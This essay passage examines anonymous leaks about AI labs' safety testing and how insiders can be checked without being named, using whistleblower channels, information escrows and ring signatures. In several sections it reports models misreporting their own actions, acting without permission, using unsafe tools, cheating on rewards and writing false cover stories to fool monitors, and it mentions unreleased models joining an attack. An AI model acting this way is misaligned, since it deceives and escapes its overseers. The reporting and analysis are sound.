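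Employees had a reason to be vague about such matters. Fortune (2024) interviewed current and former OpenAI staff that autumn about tensions at the company, and all of them asked for anonymity because they feared breaking nondisclosure clauses. OpenAI replied that it disagreed with many of the article's characterizations. When a company doesn't say what an article got wrong, its denial is as hard to check as a complaint about rushed testing that doesn't name the test.

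In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had only days to evaluate new models, and that some had less than a week for o3, the company's next reasoning model. Testers of GPT-4 had six months. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied by name that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

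Both sides' comparisons are incomplete. The Post's report suggests that OpenAI had already shortened its tests a year earlier, if the two newspapers were counting the same kind of test. Days are also an imperfect measure of work. Two people testing for 30 days put in 60 person-days, while ten people testing for five days put in 50, and automated tests could make up the difference. But one person told the Financial Times that testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. Extra staff and automation may not speed up discoveries that depend on people trying something, thinking about it and trying again.

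The strongest complaint in that article was about OpenAI's promise to test versions of its models that it had specially trained to reveal dangerous abilities. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent and with an older, less capable model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said on the record that the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping its commitment.

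Within a week, OpenAI released o3, and METR wrote in its own evaluation that it had relatively little time to test the model. That supported the claim about outside groups without anyone having to identify the eight sources.

Later test results don't show whether the complaints were justified. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for problems such as flattery and willingness to help with dangerous acts. According to Mezha's Ukrainian report *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as its own models but had concerns about GPT-4o. These were not the tests that employees said OpenAI had rushed, and a model can turn out to be safe even if the lab released it before anyone had good reason to think so.

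### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The article, reprinted by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, cites no unnamed sources and takes most of its account of the decision from an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* notes that OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the story. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision the same day.

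The Journal may have first heard about the decision from a leaker, but what it published reads like a disclosure that OpenAI authorized. The case is useful to compare with the others because companies can also be selective about what they disclose.

Jain said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. He said it was also more likely to push ahead without permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain gave a similar explanation and said that OpenAI sets an "extremely high bar" for safety before releasing a model. Neither article gives the scores, how far they fell, or the level that would have been good enough, so an outsider couldn't check OpenAI's judgment.

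The disclosure had drawbacks and benefits for OpenAI. The company admitted that a model it had planned to sell had failed its tests. But readers also learned that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, and that OpenAI was willing to hold it back. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company has often launched products, so it also explained why this model would be missing.

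Jain's explanation concerned a public release, which leaves open whether OpenAI's staff would keep using the model. This matters because many of the known security incidents involved internal models that the company never meant to release. It is also unclear how final the decision was. The September coverage gave the impression that the release had been cancelled, but on 18 November OpenAI described a delay while developers brought the model up to its safety standards, according to Inc. Russia.

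### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November, Mills reported in Axios that many employees had doubts about releasing the newest models of Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen sources told her that the models were "difficult, if not impossible," to contain or control in internal tests. They gave two main reasons: models trained with rewards get better at cheating to earn them, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

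Mills also pointed to events that readers can check. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and unreleased OpenAI models had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. These events are good evidence that the labs have powerful unreleased models and have sometimes failed to contain them. They don't show that the newest models often write cover stories, or that nobody will find a way to control them.

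Outsiders can't yet assess the danger independently because the companies keep the details of unreleased models secret, as Inc. Russia notes, so readers have to rely on the sources. Mills describes the internal tests without identifying a model, a test or a failure rate. The description would fit a model that invents a cover story once in 10,000 tasks as well as one that does so in every tenth task, though the two would be very different problems.

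"Many employees" is similarly vague. If the two companies had 5,000 employees between them (an invented figure) and 25 had spoken to Mills, she would have heard from at most 0.5% of them. Her sources may have accurately described what hundreds of colleagues think, but people worried about their work tend to talk to other worried people.

Neither company denied the central claim. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Both replies are consistent with the sources being right about the models but wrong about the companies' executives. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that the report included no response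 from executives to the allegation that they would put profits ahead of safety.

Some readers saw the story as more hype. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) introduced it as "AI FUD", meaning fear, uncertainty and doubt, and noted that the labs' leaders were saying much the same in public. Two days earlier, Altman had praised an essay in which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits on AI development. The article's new and less convenient claim was that staff thought executives had lost touch with the danger. If the unnamed employees had said only that the models were powerful and risky, the article would have added little to what their bosses wanted people to hear.

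The fall in Anthropic's share price is only weak evidence against the advertising theory. That morning, before regular trading opened, the shares fell below their IPO price for the first time. But many things move a share price, and employees who owned stock could not have known in advance whether investors would be frightened or impressed.

Democratic lawmakers took the story seriously. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Their testimony would also be the best way to fill the gaps in the report, because a committee could ask them which tests they meant and how often the models had failed.

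### Questions to ask about a selective leak

Comparing these cases suggests five questions. The most important is whether the claim is specific enough to be proved wrong, like "one week of testing", rather than a vague judgment like "reckless". Named sources can also be vague. Jan Leike's post about "shiny products", quoted in Fortune (2024), left readers to guess which safety work OpenAI had neglected. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 for similar vagueness.

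It also helps to compare the conduct with a standard the lab has stated. Otherwise, the leaker and the company may never agree on how much testing is enough. The other questions are who gains from the disclosure, what a full account would add, and whether the source could have made the point without revealing technical secrets. A source seldom needs to reveal a method that would help competitors in order to show that managers broke a promise. The Information's report on Astra's design was an unusual case, since the alleged danger lay in the technique itself.

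| | Q* and the letter | Compressed testing | GPT-6.1 Astra | Doubts about unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific enough to be wrong? | The letter and its role in the firing, yes; the threat to humanity, no | Yes: one week in 2024, days instead of months in 2025 | Partly: two weaknesses, but no scores | Mostly no: no model, test or failure rate |
| A stated standard? | None cited | Promises to test, with no minimum time; a promise to test specially trained versions | OpenAI's bar for release, with no figure | None cited, though the labs' published safety rules could provide one |
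| Who gains? | Anyone defending the board; OpenAI, if investors believed it was close to AGI | Critics and competitors of OpenAI | OpenAI, by looking careful | Supporters of a pause; possibly the labs, by looking powerful |
| What would a full account add? | The letter, and a comparison with GPT-4 | The hours worked, the tests skipped and the results | Scores for both models, and any internal use | Failure rates, and how many colleagues disagree |
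| Possible without technical secrets? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the sources gave rates but not methods |

The reports on testing are the strongest, because readers can tell what evidence would disprove them and some confirmation came from a named organization. The claim that Q* led to Altman's firing was also specific enough for later testimony to count against it. The Axios report gives legislators and regulators a good reason to question the labs, but it is much weaker evidence that the models can't be controlled, a conclusion that requires test results.

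Who gains from a leak should rarely decide how it is judged. Somebody benefits from each of these stories, and with Q* and the Axios report, people with opposite aims could benefit from the same story. Knowing who gains is most useful for working out which facts a source might have left out.

### Does the leaker owe readers the whole picture?

Few leakers could give the whole picture. A tester may know one set of results and nothing about the meeting where managers discussed them. Copying every related document would make the tester easier to catch and might reveal secrets that have nothing to do with the danger. Labs are selective too when they choose which scores to publish at a model's launch. If only leakers had to tell everything, the public would hear mostly what the companies chose to release.

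But a leaker must do more than avoid literal falsehoods. American securities law offers a sensible middle standard. Companies don't have to tell investors everything, but they may not leave out an important fact if doing so makes their statements misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court illustrated the difference between a pure omission and a half-truth with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Not telling his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

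By this standard, the tester who reports that the new model gave 12 dangerous answers must also mention that the current model gave 30, if they know that. A tester who doesn't know the current model's figure has no duty to look for it, but should tell the reporter that they don't know it. Sources should also tell the reporter anything else they know that they would expect to change a fair reader's mind.

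A leaker can't always rely on the lab to supply the facts in its favor, even though it has its own records and a press office. A lawyer can leave out the other side's case because, in court, each side can demand evidence from the other and a judge hears both. A lab accused in a leak may be unable to publish its scores without helping people misuse the model, and even an honest denial may convince nobody. Leaving out a fact is also risky for the leaker's own cause. If the lab later reveals that the current model did worse, many readers will stop believing that the 12 answers were a problem at all.

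The case is harder when the missing fact would identify the source. Perhaps only three people read the biologist's memo arguing that the answers were harmless. The source can tell the reporter about the memo in confidence, and the reporter can write that some staff disagreed about how serious the answers were. If even this would leave too few suspects, the source should make a more modest claim that is fair without the memo.

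The obligation continues after publication. If a source tells a reporter that managers skipped a test, then learns that they ran it two weeks later, the source should tell the reporter. Sources who have left the company may never find out, so the reporter has to keep checking.

### What falls to the journalist

Sources often don't know what their accounts leave out, but a reporter can sometimes find out by speaking to several people. The reporter should ask how the previous model performed, whether anything has changed since the source last looked, and what the most persuasive colleague who disagrees would say. The story should include the answers and clearly distinguish what the reporter has seen from what someone only described.

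Reuters was right to admit in its Q* story that it had not seen the letter, but it handled Murati's message less well. In an early version, quoted in the forum post *Possible OpenAI’s Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind’s AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs*, Murati told employees that the letter "precipitated the board's actions". In the later version, one of the unnamed people said only that the company had acknowledged the project and the letter, and the spokesperson disputed even that. Readers who saw only the early version would have thought that a senior executive had confirmed why the board fired Altman. When a newsroom weakens a claim this important, it should tell readers what it changed.

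Reporters also have to decide when they have too little evidence to publish. Two days before the Reuters story, Fast Company suggested, based only on speculation on X, that an AGI breakthrough might explain the turmoil at OpenAI. Pixel Envy regretted having recommended another Fast Company article and argued that an editor should have rejected this one even if its theory proved right. Guessing correctly once doesn't give readers a reason to trust later guesses.

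Mills had more than two dozen sources, so she could have told readers how many worked at each company, how many had seen the test results themselves, and how many thought the problems could be solved, all without identifying a model or a person. The researcher she quoted predicted that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". That is an opinion about the future, and quoting it would be hard to justify under the Associated Press's rule against using unnamed sources for opinion or speculation. The number of insiders who share the fear would count as information and be more useful to readers.

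Vague claims also tend to become more exaggerated as other outlets repeat them. Mills wrote that control was "difficult, if not impossible", but IBTimes UK wrote that it had become "difficult or, at times, impossible", which implies that testers had sometimes lost control completely. In Freedom Bunker's headline, insiders insisted that they had built something they couldn't control, although some of Mills's sources thought the problem was fixable. A specific result, such as "3 failures in 500 trials", would be much harder to exaggerate.

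## Can an insider be checked without being named in public?

A reporter who hears of "3 failures in 500 trials" can't order a lab to produce its test records, but a regulator sometimes can, and an evaluator working inside the lab may be able to read them directly. Neither the regulator nor the evaluator has to tell the public who prompted the check. The "Right to Warn" letter, signed by 13 employees, asked for something similar, a "verifiably anonymous process".

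It is hard to make a process both verifiable and anonymous. As Berendt and Schiffner point out, a confidential source's name exists somewhere, if only in one official's memory, and that official could betray the source. An anonymous source doesn't have to trust anyone with their name, but gives the recipient less to check.

| Arrangement | Who learns the name | What someone can check | Who can ask follow-up questions | Likely failure |
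|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | The lawyer | The client's job and documents | The lawyer, including on behalf of others | The lawyer can't get the lab's records |
| Regulator | A few officials, or nobody | The lab's records, if the law allows | Officials, through a secure inbox | The conduct is legal, or nobody qualified reads the report |
| Company's own channel | A few staff, or nobody | Anything in the company's files | The company's investigators | The people accused control the investigation |
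| Outside evaluator | The evaluator | Whatever the lab lets it see | The evaluator | The lab withholds the relevant records |
| Information escrow | Possibly the operator | Whether someone else reported the same thing | The operator | No second report arrives in time |
| Ring signature | Nobody | That the signer belongs to a group | Nobody, unless the signer adds a way to reply | The group is too small, or the signer is wrong |

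### Lawyers and regulators

A lawyer can confirm that a client works at a lab, read the client's documents and file a complaint without naming the client. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a formal process for this. An anonymous source who wants a reward must sign the tip under penalty of perjury and leave the signed copy with a lawyer, who verifies the source's identity. The SEC learns the name later, before it pays any reward. The source can therefore face punishment for lying even though the employer and the public don't know who the source is.

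In July 2024, unnamed OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's nondisclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). Reuters got their letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The SEC could judge whether the agreements' wording was lawful without knowing whose they were. A complaint about a skipped test is harder for a lawyer to support, because the lab holds most of the evidence. Lawyers also work for their clients, so a lawyer's confidence in a client isn't an independent check.

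Regulators have more power to check an insider's claims. At the end of November 2025, the European Commission opened a reporting tool for people professionally connected to AI companies. They include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). The reports go to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act and can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox where people can submit documents and answer questions without giving their names.

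The same office runs a separate channel for businesses that build products on another company's model, and it requires those businesses to give a name. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page says staff need contact details to assess and handle complaints properly. The Commission presumably accepts less information from insiders because they have more to lose.

Until August 2026, the tool protected its users mainly by keeping them anonymous. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the EU's ban on retaliation began to cover reports about the AI Act. A tester in San Francisco appears to be eligible to use the tool, since users need only a professional connection to the company. But European employment law would probably offer that tester little protection if an American employer fired them.

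On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's portal, where they can stay anonymous. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) notes that her alert named no company. When the portal opened in October 2019, users had to install Tor, a free program that hides who is contacting whom, and received a code for exchanging messages with the office, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *New York Attorney General’s Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*.

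The office may not yet be able to do much about a rushed safety test. The laws Mondaq lists as already available to it concern data security, hacking and privacy. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents, but not until 1 January 2027. James announced a unit devoted to AI on 17 November, and Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported ten days later that she was still looking for attorneys to staff it. An official who doesn't know how labs test models may not know what to ask an anonymous tester.

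A regulator with the power to demand a lab's records can use a report as a lead and build its case on those records. If they show that managers skipped a test, the regulator doesn't have to rely on the source's word or reveal that there was a source. But the regulator's first request could expose the source. If officials ask only for the log of a test that three people knew about, managers will guess that one of the three talked. Asking for every test log from that year would protect the source better.

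### How anonymous is an anonymous inbox?

Tor sends a message through three computers, each of which can identify only the previous and next stops on the route. Berendt and Schiffner explain that this protects the sender unless the operators of all three collude. They consider Tor much safer than many commercial reporting systems, whose makers often promise anonymity without explaining how they provide it. Some of these systems may do little more than avoid recording the user's network address, which wouldn't stop an eavesdropper.

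Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives an address for the EU tool on integrityline.app, which belongs to a commercial reporting platform. People who might lose their jobs have good reason to want a published explanation of how the system protects them. The use of a commercial platform is not evidence that the tool is unsafe, and an outside company may have better security staff than the office it works for.

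Tor can also attract attention. In *Snitches Get Stitches*, Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues (2020) warn that an employer that monitors its network may see that someone used Tor, even if it can't read the message. If only one of the six people with access to a file used Tor that week, the employer has an obvious suspect. The researchers make the same point about the messaging app Signal, and suggest that newspapers build their leaking software into their ordinary apps so that having it wouldn't draw suspicion.

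### Reporting inside the company

OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" in June 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It published its whistleblowing policy that October and a revised version on 12 January 2026. OpenAI's revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells employees that they can report anonymously, that only people with a legitimate need to know will see the report, and that the company doesn't tolerate retaliation for concerns raised in good faith. It covers worries about AI safety as well as suspected crimes, which is important because rushing a safety test may be legal.

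The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which had given OpenAI's leaders detailed criticism of the 2024 version, called the new policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The policy had few strong rivals. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, xAI and Anthropic reported having policies that they did not publish, and the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic was set to publish its policy the next month, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

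A company can check a report more thoroughly than anyone else, because it has the files and can question everyone involved, but it may also have the strongest reason not to. Transformer criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy because reports went through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. It added that OpenAI had not committed to publishing how often employees used its channels or what came of their reports. Those figures would help employees decide whether using the channel was worth the risk. If OpenAI had acted on none of 40 safety reports, for example, an employee with a new concern would have good reason to take it elsewhere.

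The promise not to retaliate also depends on who decides whether a concern was raised in good faith. After OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it dismissed, an employee reading the policy has to guess how the company would describe a similar case.

Internal channels still matter, because most people try them first. The journalist who wrote Transformer's article has worked with many whistleblowers and says almost all of them tried an official channel without success before going to the press. Making that internal report anonymously, as California's SB 53 requires large developers to allow, would make them less obvious suspects if the story later leaked.

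### Evaluators inside the lab

An outside evaluator working at the lab may be able to check a claim without a leak. For example, a worried tester could suggest looking at the March biology tests. The evaluator could then find records showing five days of testing where the lab had promised thirty, and cite them in a report. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, but wouldn't need to know that the tester existed.

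This works only if the evaluator can see the relevant records. Anthropic's employees are not allowed to share model architectures with METR's staff because of the risk of leaks. The disputed leak about OpenAI's Astra concerned an architecture that might make a model's reasoning harder to read. If Anthropic adopted a similar one, METR might notice that the model had become harder to monitor, but an employee who told METR why would break the rule.

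Labs could narrow this gap without revealing the whole design. For example, they could let two evaluators examine the architecture on site and report only whether it hid more of the model's reasoning. The lab could still refuse, because evaluators have no legal power to demand records and can work inside only as long as the lab lets them. An evaluator who disagrees with a redaction, like those OpenAI made in its pilot with METR, can complain publicly but may lose access as a result.

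Evaluators can't promise much protection either. After OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact for METR, employees may hesitate to speak frankly to evaluators unless the lab puts in writing what they are allowed to discuss.

### Waiting for a second report

Many people would support a complaint but don't want to be the first to make it. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues describe how rumors about the film producer Harvey Weinstein circulated for years while few of his victims spoke publicly. After The New York Times reported in 2017 that he had paid off at least eight women, dozens more accused him. They were now less likely to face him alone and more likely to be believed.

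The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a way around this problem in *Information Escrows* (2012). In ordinary business, an escrow agent holds money until both sides have met agreed conditions. An information escrow does the same with a report:

1. An employee writes down what happened and gives the report to a trusted agent.
2. The agent seals it and tells nobody.
3. If a second employee submits a report about the same conduct, the agent compares the two.
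4. If they match, the agent releases both to someone who can act on them. If no match arrives, the report stays sealed.

Ayres and Unkovic's main example was sexual harassment, where the first person to complain often faces the most disbelief. At an AI lab, two testers who had each noticed a skipped test could learn that they weren't alone without sounding out colleagues who might tell a manager.

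Matching reports are also good evidence if the two testers wrote them independently. The agent has to check that the testers didn't plan the reports together or hear the same rumor.

Psst, a nonprofit that helps tech workers raise concerns, applies the idea in its digital Safe, which it describes as "matching information to reduce risk and build strength in numbers". Psst also warns visitors to its website not to use a work computer or public Wi-Fi, since sealing a report offers little protection if the employer was monitoring the employee who wrote it.

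The main drawback of an escrow is the wait. Suppose one tester has submitted a report, and each colleague who knows about the skipped test has a 10% chance of submitting one in any month. The numbers in this table are invented or are calculated from that assumption.

| Colleagues who also know | Chance of a match within a month | Average wait | Chance the report is still sealed after three months |
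|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Forever | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 10 months | 73% |
| 4 | 34% | About 3 months | 28% |
| 10 | 65% | About 1.5 months | 4% |

Some people who tested OpenAI's o3 reportedly had less than a week to do it. A warning in escrow would probably have stayed sealed until after the release, even if ten colleagues had known about the same problem. Escrow is much better suited to a pattern of conduct, such as a manager who cuts testing short before every launch, than to a single imminent release. An escrow could reduce the risk of delay by letting people set a date when the agent must open their report even without a match, but anyone whose report was opened this way would be speaking alone.

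Somebody also has to decide which reports match. Two complaints about the same harasser share a name, but one tester might report that managers "cut the biology evaluation" while another writes that they "accepted incomplete results". Software could miss the connection. A lawyer would be more likely to see it, but would have to read the reports, so another person would know what they contain. The employer could also submit a fake report to learn whether a real one exists. To prevent this, the agent would need to check both people's identities before releasing anything, so an escrow usually can't be entirely anonymous.

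### Signing as a member of a group

In *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), the cryptographers Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman described a method that needs no trusted agent. Their example is a cabinet minister who wants to tell a journalist something embarrassing about the prime minister. The journalist needs to know that the message comes from a cabinet member, but the minister doesn't want even the journalist to know which one.

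Their solution, a ring signature, relies on pairs of keys. Each person has a public key that anyone can look up and a private key that they keep secret. Anyone can use the public key to turn one number into another, but only someone with the private key can work backward from the result. Suppose Alice wants to sign a message as "one of Alice, Ben and Chen":

1. She uses a standard formula to turn the message into a target number, say 47. Changing the message would change the target.
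2. She picks random numbers for Ben and Chen and runs them through their public keys. The results are 82 and 31.
3. The three results must add up to a number ending in 47. Ben's and Chen's add up to 113, so hers must be 34, for a total of 147.
4. She uses her private key to work backward from 34 to the number that produces it.
5. She publishes the message with the three names and the three starting numbers.

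A reporter can run the starting numbers through the three public keys, get 34, 82 and 31, and see that the total ends in 47. Somebody must have used a private key to produce that total, but any of the three could have done so. The real method uses enormous numbers and combines them in a more complicated way, because forgers could defeat simple addition. Even someone with unlimited computing power could not tell from the signature alone which of the three signed.

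Alice needs Ben's and Chen's public keys, but not their permission or any help from their employer. Many engineers have published keys on GitHub, so a tester might be able to sign as one of 200 named employees of a lab. Managers and lawyers are less likely to have published keys, which limits who can be included in the ring.

The signature proves only that the signer holds one of the private keys. It doesn't show that the signer could open the test results, or that the claim is true. Outsiders would be like a reporter who has seen only a work badge. They also couldn't ask Alice questions unless she included a new email address in the message.

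A ring of 200 people may protect the signer much less than it seems to. If the message describes a meeting that only 20 of them attended, managers can ignore the other 180. A ring of three barely protects anyone. Two ring signatures from the same lab could also both be Alice's, which would make one source look like two. Cryptographers have since developed versions that reveal when the same person signs twice, without revealing who it is.

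Ring signatures also raise the question of what a leaker owes to colleagues. Alice has put Ben's and Chen's names on an accusation without asking them, and neither can prove that he didn't sign it. Rivest, Shamir and Tauman show that if Alice generates the random numbers in a particular way, she can later prove that Ben didn't sign without revealing that she did. An anonymous leaker could use this to help a colleague whom managers had wrongly accused, but it would increase suspicion of everyone left in the ring.

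### Why technology isn't enough

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues set out to build better technology for whistleblowers but concluded that it would address only a small part of the problem. In cases published by a British whistleblowing charity, they found that usually only a handful of people had known the information, and sometimes only one. Hiding a sender's network address does little to protect the only person who could have sent the message.

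They describe the source's choice as a game in which staying silent has a payoff of zero. The source, whom they also call Alice, approaches a reporter, who believes her with probability *w*. If the reporter doesn't believe her, her payoff is *a*, which may be negative because she has taken a risk for nothing. If the reporter does, her payoff depends on whether her boss tries to suppress the story or find her, and on whether a regulator protects her. If *E* is her average payoff when she is believed, she should speak when (1 − *w*)*a* + *wE* is greater than zero.

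Suppose Alice's payoff from speaking is −2 if the reporter doubts her (*a*) and 3 if the reporter believes her (*E*). If the reporter has a 30% chance of believing her, her expected payoff is −0.5 and she should stay silent. If showing a work badge or using a ring signature raises the chance to 60%, her expected payoff is 1 and she should speak. But if her boss can easily identify her and no regulator will help, *E* might fall to −5. Being believed would then leave her worse off than being doubted, so a badge or signature wouldn't help her.

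According to *Snitches Get Stitches*, the least researched of the technical problems is how to help sources prove that they are genuine. One of the paper's suggestions is that a source could send a reporter a photograph of an identity card in a message that disappears after five minutes. But at OpenAI, investigators noticed that some of the dismissed researchers had used disappearing messages, so the precaution may itself look suspicious if an employer searches the phone.

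The paper also suggests that sources report to someone more powerful. When the researchers find a flaw in a payment system, they now tell banking regulators, who can make the banks fix it, instead of the banks, which might threaten to sue. Few regulators have that much power over AI labs, and none has spent decades mainly inspecting how labs test models.

Berendt and Schiffner reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They think technology can make retaliation impossible by hiding the source, law can forbid it, and an organization's own habits can make it unattractive to the employer. They call these the three sides of a triangle and argue that none is reliable alone. Technology can't hide a source if the details of the report identify them, and a ban doesn't deter every employer.

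They also describe a gap between the first two. Italy's anti-corruption agency reported in 2019 that public offices processed anonymous reports on the understanding that there was "no whistleblower to protect". But the person who wrote an anonymous report needs protection as soon as somebody works out who it is. Officials who forget this might pass the full text of a tester's report to the lab because they see no name to remove.

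The third side of the triangle is what Berendt and Schiffner call "error culture". Hospitals and airlines have systems in which staff report mistakes, often anonymously, so that others can learn from them. If managers treat a report as useful information, they have less reason to look for its author. A lab could respond this way when a team accidentally runs a test with the wrong settings. That response is harder to imagine when an executive has deliberately cut testing short to meet a launch date. Berendt and Schiffner accept that some conduct is wrongdoing, not error, and that somebody has to say so.

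### How much conflict remains?

Under these arrangements, a lawyer or regulator can question the source without telling the employer who it is. Under rules like the SEC's, a source who lies can also be prosecuted. The source can therefore be held to account without being named in public, as long as the questioner is competent and has reason to be thorough.

The public still has to trust that person. Sagar's objection to overseers who work in secret applies equally to someone who receives reports that nobody else sees. Regulators could answer much of this objection by publishing how many reports they received about AI labs, how many they confirmed and what the labs had to change. They can do this without describing any case in enough detail to expose a source.

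The conflict over details is much harder to remove, because the details that make a claim easy to check may also identify its source, whatever inbox or signature the source uses. A regulator helps somewhat, because a source can give it details that no newspaper could safely print. But once officials put the allegation to the lab, managers will hear at least some of those details. A tester on a team of three should assume that managers will work out who made the report, and should choose a recipient who can offer legal protection over one who offers only anonymity.

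Executives accused by a source they can't identify are better off with a confidential investigation than with an anonymously sourced newspaper story. The investigator can show them the records and consider their explanation before anyone publishes an accusation. If the records clear them, the story may never appear.

A sealed report or a regulator's private inquiry doesn't help much if nobody with the power to check the claim is willing to act, or if the danger is legal and the lab's board has approved it. The insider may then need public pressure, which neither can create. Legislators can apply that pressure with less risk to the insider by questioning them in private, without naming them publicly, and then requiring the lab's executives to answer questions about the tests they described at a public hearing.
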